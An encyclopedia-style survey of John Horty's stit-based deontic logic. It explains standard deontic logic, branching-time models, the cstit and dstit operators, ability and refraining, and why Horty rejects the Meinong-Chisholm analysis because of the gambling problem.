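# Agency and Deontic Logic: Horty's Stit Framework for Who Ought to Do What, and Its Use for Robots

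## Deontic logic, and why it needs agents

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Philosophers use it to work out what follows from moral and legal statements, and computer scientists use it to write rules that a program can check. Most early systems deal with states of affairs, as in "it ought to be that the streets are clean", and leave open who has to clean them. In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), the philosopher John Horty combined deontic logic with stit logic, a logic of action named after the phrase "seeing to it that". Formulas in the combined system can express what a particular agent ought to bring about, and their truth depends on the choices open to that agent. Researchers have since tried to use the system to write down the duties of hospital robots, self-driving cars and learning machines.

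### Standard deontic logic

*Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken's overview of the field, traces deontic logic as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. Islamic thinkers of the tenth century, and European ones before the fourteenth, had already noticed that obligation behaves rather like necessity. Something is possible if its failure to happen is not necessary, and permissible if its failure to happen is not obligatory. Logicians therefore treat "it ought to be that" as a modal operator, an expression that turns one sentence into another, as "it is necessary that" does. If ○A stands for "it ought to be that A" and ¬ for "not", then "it is permitted that A" is ¬○¬A, and "it is prohibited that A" is ○¬A.

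The benchmark system is standard deontic logic (SDL). It contains ordinary propositional logic, including the rule that B follows from A together with A → B ("if A then B"), and adds two axioms and one further rule:

- **K:** ○(A → B) → (○A → ○B). If it ought to be that B holds if A does, and it ought to be that A, then it ought to be that B.
- **D:** ○A → ¬○¬A. Nothing is both obligatory and prohibited.
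- **Necessitation:** if A is a theorem, then ○A is a theorem too.

In *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre call this theory "unusually simple and elegant". Whatever is necessary is true, so the analogy with necessity suggests one more axiom, ○A → A. SDL leaves it out because people break their obligations.

Necessitation looks odd as a claim about duty, since it makes it obligatory that it either rains or does not rain, and few logicians defend it as more than a convenience. Together with K, it implies that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. If B follows from A, then A → B is a theorem, necessitation yields ○(A → B), and K yields ○A → ○B. Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that, by this reasoning, if it ought to be that you mail a letter, then it ought to be that you mail it or burn it. Some logicians answer that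 the conclusion is true but odd to say, while others give up the principle. Horty's account of "ought to be" keeps the principle, and McNamara, in a review also titled *Agency and Deontic Logic*, finds it unfortunate that Horty's book does not discuss it.

The standard account of when ○A is true uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. For each world, some worlds are ideal relative to it, meaning that everything obligatory in the first world holds in them. ○A is true at a world exactly when A is true at every world that is ideal relative to it. Each world must have at least one ideal world, and D depends on this. If A and ¬A were both obligatory, both would have to hold in that ideal world, which is impossible.

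In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), you have borrowed a friend's car and must return it by noon with at least as much charge in the battery as when you took it. In every ideal world the car is back by noon, so returning it by then is obligatory and failing to do so is prohibited. The battery is full in some ideal worlds and only as full as before in others, so a full charge is optional. SDL also classifies both buying your friend dinner and the colour of your socks as optional, so it doesn't distinguish what goes beyond the call of duty from what is morally indifferent.

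One can also derive the ideal worlds from a ranking in which, of any two worlds, either one is better or they are equally good. If there is always a world at least as good as all the others, and the ideal worlds are the best ones, the resulting logic is again SDL. Horty's semantics starts from this ranking-based version.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

In standard deontic logic (SDL), the sentence "it ought to be that the patient is treated" can be written ○p, which is true if somebody treats the patient in every ideal world. The formula doesn't specify whose duty it is. It is the same whether the duty falls on the doctor, the night nurse, or a manager who should have hired another doctor. SDL has other well-known problems, such as Chisholm's paradox about duties that arise when someone breaks another duty, but Horty's framework starts from the missing agent.

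Building the agent into the operator does not solve the problem, because the new operator still can't express that an agent ought not to do something. Suppose ○ means "the visitor ought to see to it that", for some visitor to the ward, and p means that the patient is treated. To express that the visitor ought not to treat the patient, ¬○p is too weak, because it means only that the visitor has no duty to treat. ○¬p is too strong, because it would oblige the visitor to make sure that nobody else treats the patient either. The negation has to go between the obligation and the action, which is impossible when a single operator expresses both.

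So the logic needs a separate operator for action. If Ep means "the visitor sees to it that p", then ○¬Ep means that the visitor must not treat the patient, and ○E¬p means that the visitor must prevent treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes five such claims about a woman and a candle, including that she ought not to light it and that she ought to bring it about that it is not lit. The second is usually stronger because it also requires her to stop other people from lighting the candle.

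Adding an action operator doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether "she ought to do it" means the same as "it ought to be that she does it". Von Wright's original system applied "obligatory" and "permitted" to acts. Most later logicians applied them to propositions instead, and Bartha (2002), in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, another review of Horty's book, gives two reasons. Possible worlds provided a clear semantics for "ought to be", and moving the "ought" to the front of a sentence seemed to leave its meaning unchanged. For example, "Arthur ought to visit his mother" seemed equivalent to "it ought to be that Arthur visits his mother".

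Peter Geach attacked this habit in "Whatever happened to deontic logic?", which Lokhorst (1999) summarises in *Geach's Deontic Quantifier*. Geach held that "ought" belongs to the predicate. "We ought to pay" attributes to us the property of being obliged to pay, rather than attaching "it ought to be the case that" to the sentence "we pay". One of his examples goes back to St. Anselm in the eleventh century. "John ought to beat up Tom" can be true when "Tom ought to be beaten up by John" is false, since the first puts a duty on John and the second seems to put one on Tom. But "John beats up Tom" and "Tom is beaten up by John" describe the same state of affairs, so SDL, which treats "ought" as an operator on propositions, makes the two "ought" sentences equivalent.

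Lokhorst replies that Geach's proposal does not undermine the standard approach. One can define Geach's "ought" inside an ordinary modal system by adding a device for forming predicates from formulas, and the formulas for John and Tom then differ. The reply is logically correct but misses much of Geach's point. The two formulas differ only because a name inside the scope of ○ may pick out different people in different worlds. If "John" and "Tom" each pick out the same person in every world, the formulas are equivalent again, and neither marks John as the one who has to act.

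Horty sides with von Wright and Geach. As Bartha puts the position, deontic logic has to separate evaluative statements, about what ought to be the case, from prescriptive ones, about what particular agents ought to do, and deontic reasoning is typically about the prescriptive kind. Unlike Geach, Horty keeps propositional operators and adds agents and their options to the models.

### Moments, histories and values

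What an agent ought to do depends on what can still happen. SDL's worlds don't represent which possibilities remain open at a given time, so Horty replaces them with a branching tree.

The points of the tree are *moments*. McNamara suggests thinking of a moment as a slice of a possible world, everything that is the case at once, rather than as a second on a clock. The tree orders moments from earlier to later and can branch only toward the future, so each moment has exactly one past but may have many futures. A *history* is a single path through the tree that extends as far as possible in both directions. Several histories can pass through the same moment and diverge later.

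In one example, a hospital patient has an infection and the doctor has not yet acted. This moment, m, is at the foot of the tree, and two branches rise from it. The left branch leads to a moment m₁, at which the doctor has given the treatment, and divides there into histories h₁ and h₂. The right branch leads to a moment m₂, at which the doctor has let the chance to treat pass, and divides there into h₃ and h₄. A number above each history shows how good it is.

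| History | What happens after m | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | The doctor treats the patient, who recovers within a week | 10 |
| h₂ | The doctor treats the patient, who recovers within a month | 8 |
| h₃ | The doctor does not treat the patient, who recovers with lasting damage | 4 |
| h₄ | The doctor does not treat the patient, who dies | 0 |

The patient recovers at some moment after m on histories h₁, h₂ and h₃, but not on h₄. The moment alone therefore does not determine whether "The patient will recover" is true, so the framework assigns truth values at pairs of a moment and a history through it, written m/h. The statement is true at m/h₃, for example, and false at m/h₄. The choice of history makes no difference to a simple statement about the past, because all the histories through m share one past.

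A sentence is *settled true* at a moment if it is true there on every history that passes through that moment. At m it is settled that the patient has an infection, but whether the patient will recover is not. At m₁ only h₁ and h₂ remain, and the patient recovers on both, so recovery is settled. This treatment of the future is controversial because it implies that a prediction about an open matter is neither true nor false at the moment itself. McNamara notes that Horty's book adopts the view without defending it.

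A function called Value gives each history one number, shown in the table. That number stays the same from moment to moment, although the set of histories still available shrinks. For "ought to be", only the order of the numbers matters, so 4, 3, 2 and 1 would work as well as 10, 8, 4 and 0. The tree contains no probabilities.

"It ought to be that A" is true at a moment if A is true on all the best histories through that moment. Some trees have no best history, because for every history there is a better one. The general definition covers these trees too: ○A is true at m/h if there is a history h′ through m such that A is true at m/h′ and also at m/h″ for every history h″ through m that is at least as good as h′. On the ward the best history is h₁, so at m it ought to be that the doctor treats the patient. All the principles of SDL hold under this definition, and so does a version of "ought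 implies can": if ○A is true at m, then A is true on at least one history through m.

McNamara objects to this last feature. It is now settled that some children will die of starvation, yet that ought not to be the case. The ward example has the same problem. The patient has the infection on every history through m, including the best one, so by the definition it ought to be that the patient has an infection. At m₂ the best remaining history is h₃, on which the patient suffers lasting damage, so it ought to be that the patient suffers lasting damage. This seems wrong as an account of what people usually mean by "ought to be". The objection is weaker against an account of what agents ought to do, since nobody can choose a history that is already closed.

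Bartha has a different worry, that models with a single value for how good a history is for everybody can't represent a conflict between one person's interest and the common good. A single value suits the broadly utilitarian theory Horty develops. To represent other moral theories, Bartha would let the ranking vary from agent to agent and allow some histories to be incomparable.

### Where the framework came from

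The branching picture of time goes back to Arthur Prior's work on tense logic, the logic of "it was the case that" and "it will be the case that". Richmond Thomason developed it in *Indeterminist Time and Truth-value Gaps* (1970) and published a paper in 1981 on basing deontic logic on tense logic. Nuel Belnap adopted Thomason's rule that truth is relative to a moment and a history.

The action operator has a separate origin. Brian Chellas introduced an operator for "sees to it that" in *The Logical Form of Imperatives* in 1969. Roughly, an agent sees to it that A if A is true on every history under the agent's control at the time. Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed their own theory in the 1980s and gave stit its name. Chellas's *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (1992) compares the two theories. Chellas had treated time as a single line, with histories as different courses of events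 along it, whereas Belnap and Perloff arranged moments in a tree and described a choice as a group of histories running through a moment. Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu collected the theory in *Facing the Future* (2001), which incorporates earlier work by Horty.

Horty first published the deontic part of the framework in *Agency and obligation* (1996). The article introduces an operator for what an agent ought to do and bases it on dominance, which decision theorists use to compare options when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. The 2001 book extends the analysis to conditional obligations, to groups, and to sequences of choices over time.

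## How stit logic represents choice and action

The branching tree of moments and histories shows what may happen, but not who controls it. Stit logic adds a set of agents and a function called Choice, which divides the histories through a moment according to what an agent can do there. On the ward, the doctor can either treat the patient at m or not, so the doctor's choice divides the four histories into {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}. Treating the patient rules out h₃ and h₄ but leaves h₁ and h₂ open, because the doctor does not control whether recovery takes a week or a month.

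### Actions as sets of histories

Let H_m be the set of histories through a moment m. For an agent α, Choice(α, m) is a partition of H_m, which divides it into non-empty sets that do not overlap and together contain every history in H_m. These sets are called choice cells, and each represents one action available to α at m. The cell containing a history h in H_m, written Choice(α, m)(h), represents the action that α performs at m on h. If α has no real choice at m, the only cell is H_m itself.

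This leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by an action. The models contain no intentions, and actions have no duration. Canavotto (2020) points out in *Where Responsibility Takes You* that a cell is one performance at one moment rather than a repeatable type of action. McNamara adds that a cell covers everything the agent does at that moment, so the theory has no separate account of a smaller action such as calling someone. The models do represent control, in the sense of which futures the agent's action excludes.

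Choice has to satisfy two constraints. One is *no choice between undivided histories*. Two histories are undivided at m if they share some later moment, and any action at m that contains one of them must contain the other. For example, h₁ and h₂ share the later moment m₁ and separate only there, so the doctor's cells at m cannot be {h₁}, {h₂} and {h₃, h₄}. Those cells would let the doctor choose, at m, a recovery within a week over a recovery within a month. If the doctor can speed up the recovery, perhaps with a second dose, that choice belongs at m₁.

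The other constraint is *independence of agents*. Whichever available action each agent performs at m, there must be at least one history on which they all perform those actions together. Suppose a nurse at m also had the cells {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}. No history would then contain both the doctor's action of treating the patient and the nurse's action of preventing treatment, so by treating the patient the doctor would deprive the nurse of an available action at the same moment. *Session 9*, a set of teaching notes from Ruhr University Bochum, has a similar case about dancing. If Tim sees to it that he dances with Tom, Tom cannot at the same moment see to it that they don't dance. In a model that respects independence, Tim can instead offer to dance, Tom can accept or refuse, and they dance only if Tim offers and Tom accepts.

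Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, call independence the central axiom of stit theory and read it as freedom of choice, which they distinguish from freedom of will and freedom of action. Even without independence, some combination of actions occurs on every history, since each history lies in exactly one cell for each agent. Independence adds the strong assumption that every combination is possible, which is harder to believe when two people are each trying to take the last chair.

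### Two ways of seeing to it

With Choice in place, the two main stit operators have short definitions:

- **cstit:** [α cstit: A] is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in Choice(α, m)(h).
- **dstit:** [α dstit: A] is true at m/h if [α cstit: A] is true at m/h and A is false at m/h″ for at least one history h″ in H_m.

The "c" is for Chellas and the "d" for "deliberative". According to Canavotto, Franz von Kutschera proposed the deliberative operator in 1986 and Horty suggested it independently in 1989. Its name alludes to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about what lies in the future and could be otherwise.

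□A means that A is settled true, i.e. true on every history through the moment. [α dstit: A] is then equivalent to [α cstit: A] ∧ ¬□A, and [α cstit: A] is equivalent to [α dstit: A] ∨ □A. Since each operator can be defined using the other and □, Horty mostly works with cstit, which has the simpler logic.

A second ward example shows how they differ. At a moment n, the doctor (α) either gives a patient an injection or does not, and the nurse (β) either stays with the patient for the night or leaves. There are five histories.

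| History | Doctor | Nurse | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | injects | stays | The patient survives |
| g₂ | injects | leaves | The patient survives |
| g₃ | injects | leaves | The patient has an allergic reaction and dies |
| g₄ | does not inject | stays | The nurse raises the alarm and the patient survives |
| g₅ | does not inject | leaves | The patient dies |

The doctor's cells are {g₁, g₂, g₃} and {g₄, g₅}, and the nurse's are {g₁, g₄} and {g₂, g₃, g₅}. Each of the doctor's cells shares at least one history with each of the nurse's, so the agents are independent. The histories g₂ and g₃ separate only later in the night, when the reaction does or does not set in, and at n they are in the same cell for both agents. The next table lists the histories on which each formula is true at n.

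| A | A itself | [α cstit: A] | [α dstit: A] | [β cstit: A] | [β dstit: A] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient gets the injection | g₁, g₂, g₃ | g₁, g₂, g₃ | g₁, g₂, g₃ | none | none |
| The patient survives the night | g₁, g₂, g₄ | none | none | g₁, g₄ | g₁, g₄ |
| The patient has an infection | all | all | none | all | none |

On g₁ the nurse sees to it that the patient survives. The doctor does not see to it, because the injection alone leaves g₃ open. On g₂ the patient survives, but neither the nurse nor the doctor sees to it.

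The infection is settled at n, so under cstit both the doctor and the nurse see to it. The same holds for every settled truth, because a cell is a subset of H_m, and anything true on all the histories in H_m is true on all the histories in the cell, whatever the agent does. Under cstit, everyone sees to it that the past was as it was and that two and two make four. The extra condition in dstit rules out all such cases.

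It also makes dstit a less regular operator than cstit, whose logic is S5, the standard modal logic in which an operator behaves like "it is necessary that". The table compares the two on some basic principles, most of which the Bochum notes prove or refute for dstit.

| Principle | cstit | dstit |
|---|---|---|
| If α sees to A, then A is true | holds | holds |
| If α sees to A, then α sees to it that α sees to A | holds | holds |
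| If α sees to A and α sees to B, then α sees to A ∧ B | holds | holds |
| If α sees to A ∧ B, then α sees to A | holds | fails |
| If A is a theorem, then α sees to A | holds | fails |
| If α does not see to A, then α sees to it that α does not see to A | holds | fails |

The ward example gives a counterexample for the fourth row. On g₁ the doctor sees to it, by dstit, that the patient has an infection *and* gets the injection, since that combination was avoidable, but does not see to the infection itself. More generally, if α sees to A by dstit and B follows from A, then either α also sees to B or B was already settled.

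Independence implies that if one agent α sees to it that another agent β sees to A, then A was already settled. To prove this for cstit, suppose that α's action guarantees that β sees to A, and take any history h through the moment. By independence, the action β performs on h shares some history h′ with α's action. On h′ β sees to A, so A is true on every history in β's action, including h. Since h could be any history, A is settled. As Canavotto notes, this rules out any non-trivial representation of one agent making another do something. The doctor can order the nurse to stay, but the order has to change what the nurse can do at a later moment.

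### Ability

A natural way to express "α is able to see to it that A" is ◇[α cstit: A]. This formula is true at a moment if at least one of α's cells at that moment contains only histories on which A is true. By staying, the nurse is able to see to it that the patient survives, but the doctor is not able to do so because each of the doctor's two actions leaves open a history on which the patient dies.

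Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that ability is not a kind of possibility, because it violates two laws that possibility obeys. The first is that whatever is true is possible (A → ◇A). But a hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. The second is that if a disjunction is possible, at least one side of it is possible (◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B)). But someone drawing from a face-down pack can draw a card that is red or black, yet cannot draw a red one on request, nor a black one.

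Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, answer that ability combines possibility with agency. Kenny's examples show that ◇ alone does not express ability, but ◇[α cstit: …] obeys neither of the two laws. As in the darts example, the patient survives on g₂ although the doctor lacks the ability to see to it. As in the card example, the doctor can, by injecting, see to it that the patient either gets the injection and survives or gets the injection and dies, but cannot see to either one in particular.

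The reply works well as logic, but it fits Kenny's card example less well. Suppose the order of the pack is already settled and drawing each card is a separate action. Some of those actions then guarantee a red card, so according to the formula, the person can draw one, even though they have no idea which action to choose. Kenny's verdict follows only if the model treats drawing as a single action with a random result. The formula represents what an agent's options can guarantee, and representing what the agent knows about those options requires additions to the logic. Luck also raises a linguistic difficulty, because "She can't hit the board with this throw, but she will" sounds like a contradiction, whereas the corresponding stit formula is consistent.

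Computer scientists have still found this notion of ability useful. EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of summer-school slides, uses it to translate Coalition Logic, a logic of what groups of players can bring about in a game. "The coalition has the power to achieve A" becomes "it is possible that the coalition sees to it that A is true next". The translation is correct if time proceeds in steps and the players' joint choice fixes the next moment.

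### Refraining

Refraining from something takes more than not doing it. The nurse does not see to it that it rains, but nobody would say that the nurse refrains from making it rain. In stit logic, α refrains from seeing to A if α sees to it, by dstit, that α does not see to A:

[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: A]]

The Bochum notes also define refraining in a way that sounds more passive. On this definition, α refrains from seeing to A if α does not see to A but could have, or ¬[α dstit: A] ∧ ◇[α dstit: A]. Step 2 below proves that the two definitions are equivalent. By either one, the nurse refrains from seeing to the patient's survival on g₂, g₃ and g₅. The doctor never refrains from it, because the doctor could not have seen to it.

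In dstit, refraining from refraining is the same as acting. Let D be [α dstit: A], and let R be [α dstit: ¬D], which means that α refrains from seeing to A. It is a theorem that [α dstit: ¬R] is equivalent to D.

1. D has the same truth value on every history in a given cell. It depends only on whether A is true throughout the cell and whether A is settled, and neither of these varies within the cell.
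2. R is true at m/h exactly when D is false at m/h and true on some other history through m. If R is true at m/h, then ¬D is true throughout the cell, including at h, and ¬D is not settled, so D is true somewhere. Conversely, if D is false at m/h, it is false throughout the cell by step 1, so α's action guarantees ¬D. If D is also true on some other history, then ¬D is not settled, and R is true at m/h.
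3. The same argument, with ¬D in place of A, shows that [α dstit: ¬R] is true at m/h exactly when R is false at m/h and true on some other history through m.
4. Suppose D is true at m/h. By step 2, R is false there. Since D is true, A is not settled, so A is false on some history h′, and D is false on h′ too. D is true on h, so by step 2 R is true at m/h′. By step 3, [α dstit: ¬R] is true at m/h.
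5. Suppose instead that [α dstit: ¬R] is true at m/h. By step 3, R is false at m/h and true on some other history, and by step 2 this means that D is true on some history through m. If D were false at m/h, step 2 would make R true there, which it is not. So D is true at m/h, and the proof is complete.

In the nurse's case, to refrain from refraining from seeing to the patient's survival is to stay. An agent who is able to see to something by dstit either does so or refrains.

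Steps 2 and 4 also imply that an agent is able to act if and only if it is able to refrain, a principle the Bochum notes call Aristotelian. If D is true on some history, then R is true on another, and vice versa.

With cstit, the corresponding theorem is trivial. "α sees to it that α does not see to A" is equivalent to "α does not see to A", so applying this construction twice only produces a double negation. But by that standard the nurse refrains from making it rain, so cstit gives the wrong account of refraining.

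### Whether agency requires a guarantee

Both operators require the agent's action to guarantee the result. McNamara objects with an example in which someone shoots at another person and the bullet hits. A random gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course, although none did. The shooter's action therefore includes a history on which the bullet misses, so the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit. McNamara writes that this "smacks of getting away with murder". The objection applies equally to the achievement stit, an older operator that Belnap and his co-authors use in *Facing the Future*.

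The ward example gives the same result with two people. On g₅ the doctor withholds the injection, the nurse leaves, and the patient dies. The doctor and nurse saw to the death as a group. The doctor alone did not see to it, because the nurse might have stayed, and the nurse alone did not, because the doctor might have injected.

A rule that forbids an agent from seeing to it that anyone is hit therefore does not forbid the shot. One could rewrite the rule to forbid seeing to it that the gun fires. But guns jam, so the same argument applies, and it is not clear where the rewriting would stop.

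In *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, Broersen (2011) regards it as a shortcoming of stit theory that choices always succeed, and he replaces the guarantee of success with a probability. In his example, an agent tries to open a door, believing it unlikely that anyone is holding it shut on the other side, but someone is, and the attempt fails. Broersen's models contain each agent's subjective probabilities for what the other agents, which can include nature, are choosing at the same time. Agents are always certain of their own choice. The new operator is true if the agent assigns a probability of at least c to its choice bringing about the result in the next state.

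Because the agents choose independently, the probabilities multiply. Suppose the shooter believes there is a 0.9 chance of no gust and a 0.8 chance that the victim stands still, and that the bullet hits only if both are true. The estimated chance of a hit is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the shooter sees to the hit with a chance of at least 0.7, but not at least 0.8. Ordinary stit is the special case in which the minimum chance, c, is 1. Agents must give every option open to the others a probability above zero, so the chance can be 1 only if nothing the others do could prevent the result.

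The weaker operator can apply to the shooter again, but it doesn't fully capture having done something, because it can be true even when the bullet misses. One has to add that the bullet hit. The operator also needs a threshold, and any threshold above zero will exclude some long shots that kill. Broersen has another operator, for attempts, that needs no threshold. An agent attempts A by making a choice if no alternative offers a higher chance of A and at least one offers a lower chance. Buying a lottery ticket can therefore be an attempt to win the jackpot, however poor the odds. This operator handles the shooter better, but a shooter who fires a pistol with a more accurate rifle within reach has not made the choice with the highest chance of a hit, and so by this definition has not attempted to hit anyone.

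Ability has the same problem as action, since even a champion darts player cannot guarantee a bull's-eye. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) defines a probabilistic kind of ability because most everyday human actions have only probable outcomes. An agent can achieve a result with probability p if the agent has a strategy that secures it with probability p. The champion and a hopeless player then differ in degree, which is closer to how people talk about skill.

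In work with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, Canavotto instead adds causal notions to stit. Their refined logic formalises several tests of causal responsibility. Under the but-for test, an action is a cause if the result would not have occurred without it. Under the NESS test, an action is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. The shooter's action meets the but-for test, because without the shot there would have been no hit, whatever the wind might have done. This seems a better answer to McNamara than probabilities are, because he asks who brought about something that has already happened, and the chance that it might not have happened is irrelevant to that question. Requiring a guarantee is more reasonable when the question is what an agent can be sure of achieving.

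McNamara also objects to the condition that separates dstit from cstit, which is that an agent can see to A only if A could have turned out false. If determinism is true, only one history runs through each moment, so everything is settled and nobody sees to anything in the dstit sense. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely and responsibly even if determinism is true, so this definition makes agency depend on compatibilism being false. McNamara, who cites Dag Elgesem on this point, recalls John Locke's example of a man who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Perhaps people have to *believe* that they have an option in order to deliberate, but the claim that they must actually have one is much more contentious.

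Going back to cstit doesn't help. Under cstit, the man in the locked room sees to it that he stays, but so does a prisoner who has spent the night trying to break down the door, because staying is settled for both. Probabilities don't help either, because an attempt in Broersen's sense still requires an alternative with a lower chance of success, a requirement he compares to the extra condition in dstit. The main reply from within the stit tradition is to accept the commitment. Belnap, Perloff and Xu's *Facing the Future* is subtitled "Agents and Choices in Our Indeterminist World", and McNamara recommends it as the best defence of the view. A compatibilist could keep the formal system by letting the branches stand for what the agent believes is open, but this would change what the theory is about.

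## Why "it ought to be that she does it" differs from "she ought to do it"

The obvious way to express a duty is to put ○, the operator for what ought to be, in front of cstit, the operator for action. "The doctor ought to treat the patient" then means that it ought to be that the doctor sees to the treatment. Horty calls this the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, after the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. He defends it against two well-known objections but rejects it because of a counterexample involving a five-dollar bet.

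### The analysis in stit logic

According to the analysis, "α ought to see to it that A" means ○[α cstit: A]. Setting aside trees that have no best history, ○ depends only on the best histories, so this formula is true at m if, for every best history h through m, A is true throughout Choice(α, m)(h), the choice cell that contains h.

In the first ward example, the best history is h₁, on which the doctor treats the patient and the patient recovers within a week. So it ought to be that the patient recovers within a week. The cell containing h₁ is {h₁, h₂}. The patient recovers on both histories, so the doctor ought to see to it that the patient recovers. But recovery takes a month on h₂, so it is not true that the doctor ought to see to it that the patient recovers within a week.

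As McNamara points out, the combined operator obeys all the principles of standard deontic logic (SDL). It also yields a stronger version of "ought implies can", since an agent who ought to see to A must have an action that guarantees A. Whatever an agent ought to do also ought to be, because A is true whenever someone sees to it. If dstit replaces cstit, the operator no longer obeys SDL, because the necessitation rule fails. But keeping cstit also causes a problem, because the patient's infection is settled and the doctor therefore "ought" to see to it that the patient has an infection.

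### Fred, Ginger and the medal

Geach objects that a duty to dance can be one-sided, which the analysis seems to rule out. Necessarily, Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred, so if one of these ought to be the case, so ought the other. On the analysis, it seems to follow that Fred has a duty to dance with Ginger exactly when she has a duty to dance with him. Skibra (2022), in *Ought and agency*, describes a man who promised his partner a dance but has ignored him all evening. Only the man who made the promise has a duty to dance.

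Gilbert Harman made a related objection in 1973, that "ought" sometimes evaluates a possible state of affairs and sometimes relates an agent to a course of action. In *Ought, Agents, and Actions* (2011), Schroeder credits Harman with the same comparison of active and passive sentences that Geach makes with John and Tom. Schroeder's own examples are "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill".

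Horty replies that both objections overlook the agency operator. Let p be "Fred and Ginger dance together". Then p, [Fred cstit: p] and [Ginger cstit: p] are three different claims, even though swapping the names in p makes no difference. For example, suppose that either dancer may ask the other and that neither turns down a request. Because Fred made a promise, things go best if he asks.

| | Ginger asks | Ginger waits |
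|---|---|---|
| **Fred asks** | they dance (8) | they dance (10) |
| **Fred waits** | they dance (5) | they don't dance (0) |

On the best history, Fred asks and Ginger waits. Fred's asking guarantees the dance (p), so ○[Fred cstit: p] is true, but ○[Ginger cstit: p] is false because her waiting doesn't guarantee it. The duty is therefore Fred's alone, which Geach thought the analysis could not express.

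The same device separates Harman's two uses. Ruhr University Bochum's teaching notes *Session 10* (2019) apply it to "Albert ought to win the medal". This can mean that Albert deserves the medal after his training, or that he had better win it for the team. If w stands for "Albert wins", the first reading is ○w and the second is ○[Albert cstit: w]. In the notes' model, Albert can do his best, which leads either to a win (worth 8) or to a good performance without a medal (worth 5), or he can settle for less (worth 2). Albert wins on the best history, so ○w is true. He ought to see to it that he does his best, but no action of his guarantees a win, so ○[Albert cstit: w] is false.

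McNamara is dissatisfied with the dancing model in Horty's book because neither dancer can see to it that they *don't* dance, even though a dance needs both of them. The table above has the same defect. Independence of agents makes it unavoidable for at least one of the dancers, since if Fred has an action that guarantees the dance, Ginger cannot have one that rules it out.

Suppose instead that Fred can offer and Ginger can accept or refuse, like Tim and Tom in the earlier example. Neither can see to the dance alone, so neither has a duty to do so. Fred can still have a duty to offer. But if the best history is the one with an offer and an acceptance, then by the same calculation Ginger has a duty to accept, and Geach could fairly complain that the wronged partner has an obligation after all. The problem seems to lie more in ranking histories by a single value, which ignores who owes what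 to whom, than in the Meinong-Chisholm analysis. Horty's reply refutes the logical objection, since the two formulas are not equivalent, but it is less successful as an account of promises to dance.

### The gambling problem

The verdict that Albert should do his best is reasonable, because even the worst result of trying, 5, is better than the 2 he gets otherwise. But the calculation used only the 8 and left out the 5. In Horty's gambling problem, leaving out the worst result matters.

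An agent has 5 dollars and can stake them on a double-or-nothing bet. Suppose that nothing matters except how much money the agent ends up with.

| History | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ | The agent gambles and wins | 10 |
| k₂ | The agent gambles and loses | 0 |
| k₃ | The agent does not gamble | 5 |

The agent controls whether to gamble but not how the bet turns out, so the cells are {k₁, k₂} and {k₃}. Let G be "the agent gambles".

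1. The best history is k₁, and it is the only one with the value 10.
2. On k₁ the agent performs the action {k₁, k₂}.
3. G is true on both k₁ and k₂, so [α cstit: G] is true on k₁.
4. Since [α cstit: G] is true on the only best history, ○[α cstit: G] is true.
5. By the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, the agent ought to gamble.

This is wrong because the agent cannot choose k₁. The agent can only choose {k₁, k₂}, which may lead to 10 dollars or to nothing, while refraining is certain to leave 5. Someone who keeps the money has violated no duty. (Someone who gambles hasn't either.)

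Bartha finds it "doubly strange" that the conclusion holds whatever the probabilities are. If the chance of winning is p, the bet is worth 10p dollars on average, which is more than 5 dollars only if p is above one half. With a one in a hundred chance, the bet is worth 10 cents, but the analysis still implies that the agent ought to give up 5 dollars for it. The size of the possible loss doesn't matter either. In the Ruhr University Bochum version, losing has a value of −20 and not gambling has a value of 5, and the analysis still implies a duty to gamble.

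The notes derive further formulas that make the result look even stranger: it ought to be that the agent wins, she ought to see to it that she gambles, and she ought to see to it that she does *not* see to it that she wins. The last one holds because no available action guarantees a win. It is therefore settled that she does not see to it that she wins, and under cstit she ought to see to every settled truth.

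Horty concludes that what an agent ought to do is not the same as what it ought to be that the agent does. He keeps his account of ought-to-be but replaces the analysis of ought-to-do with one based on dominance. Under the new analysis, neither gambling nor refraining is obligatory in the gambling example.

### Does the argument work?

We can state the derivation without mentioning histories. It ought to be that the agent gambles and wins, and whoever gambles and wins gambles, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. This inference uses the principle often called inheritance, that whatever follows from what ought to be also ought to be, which is also behind Ross's paradox. McNamara notes that if inheritance fails for "ought to be", Horty's case against the Meinong-Chisholm analysis is in trouble. A defender could then keep the analysis and accept that it ought to be that the agent gambles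 and wins, but deny that it ought to be that the agent gambles.

This reply requires giving up Horty's definition of ○ as well as the principle. If "the agent gambles and wins" is true on all the best histories, then "the agent gambles" is also true on all of them, so the definition makes the step valid. The defender therefore needs a different account of ought-to-be, and such accounts exist. Dowell (2025), in *Deontic Modal Expressions*, reports that many philosophers think Ross's paradox requires changes to the standard semantics, which validates inheritance.

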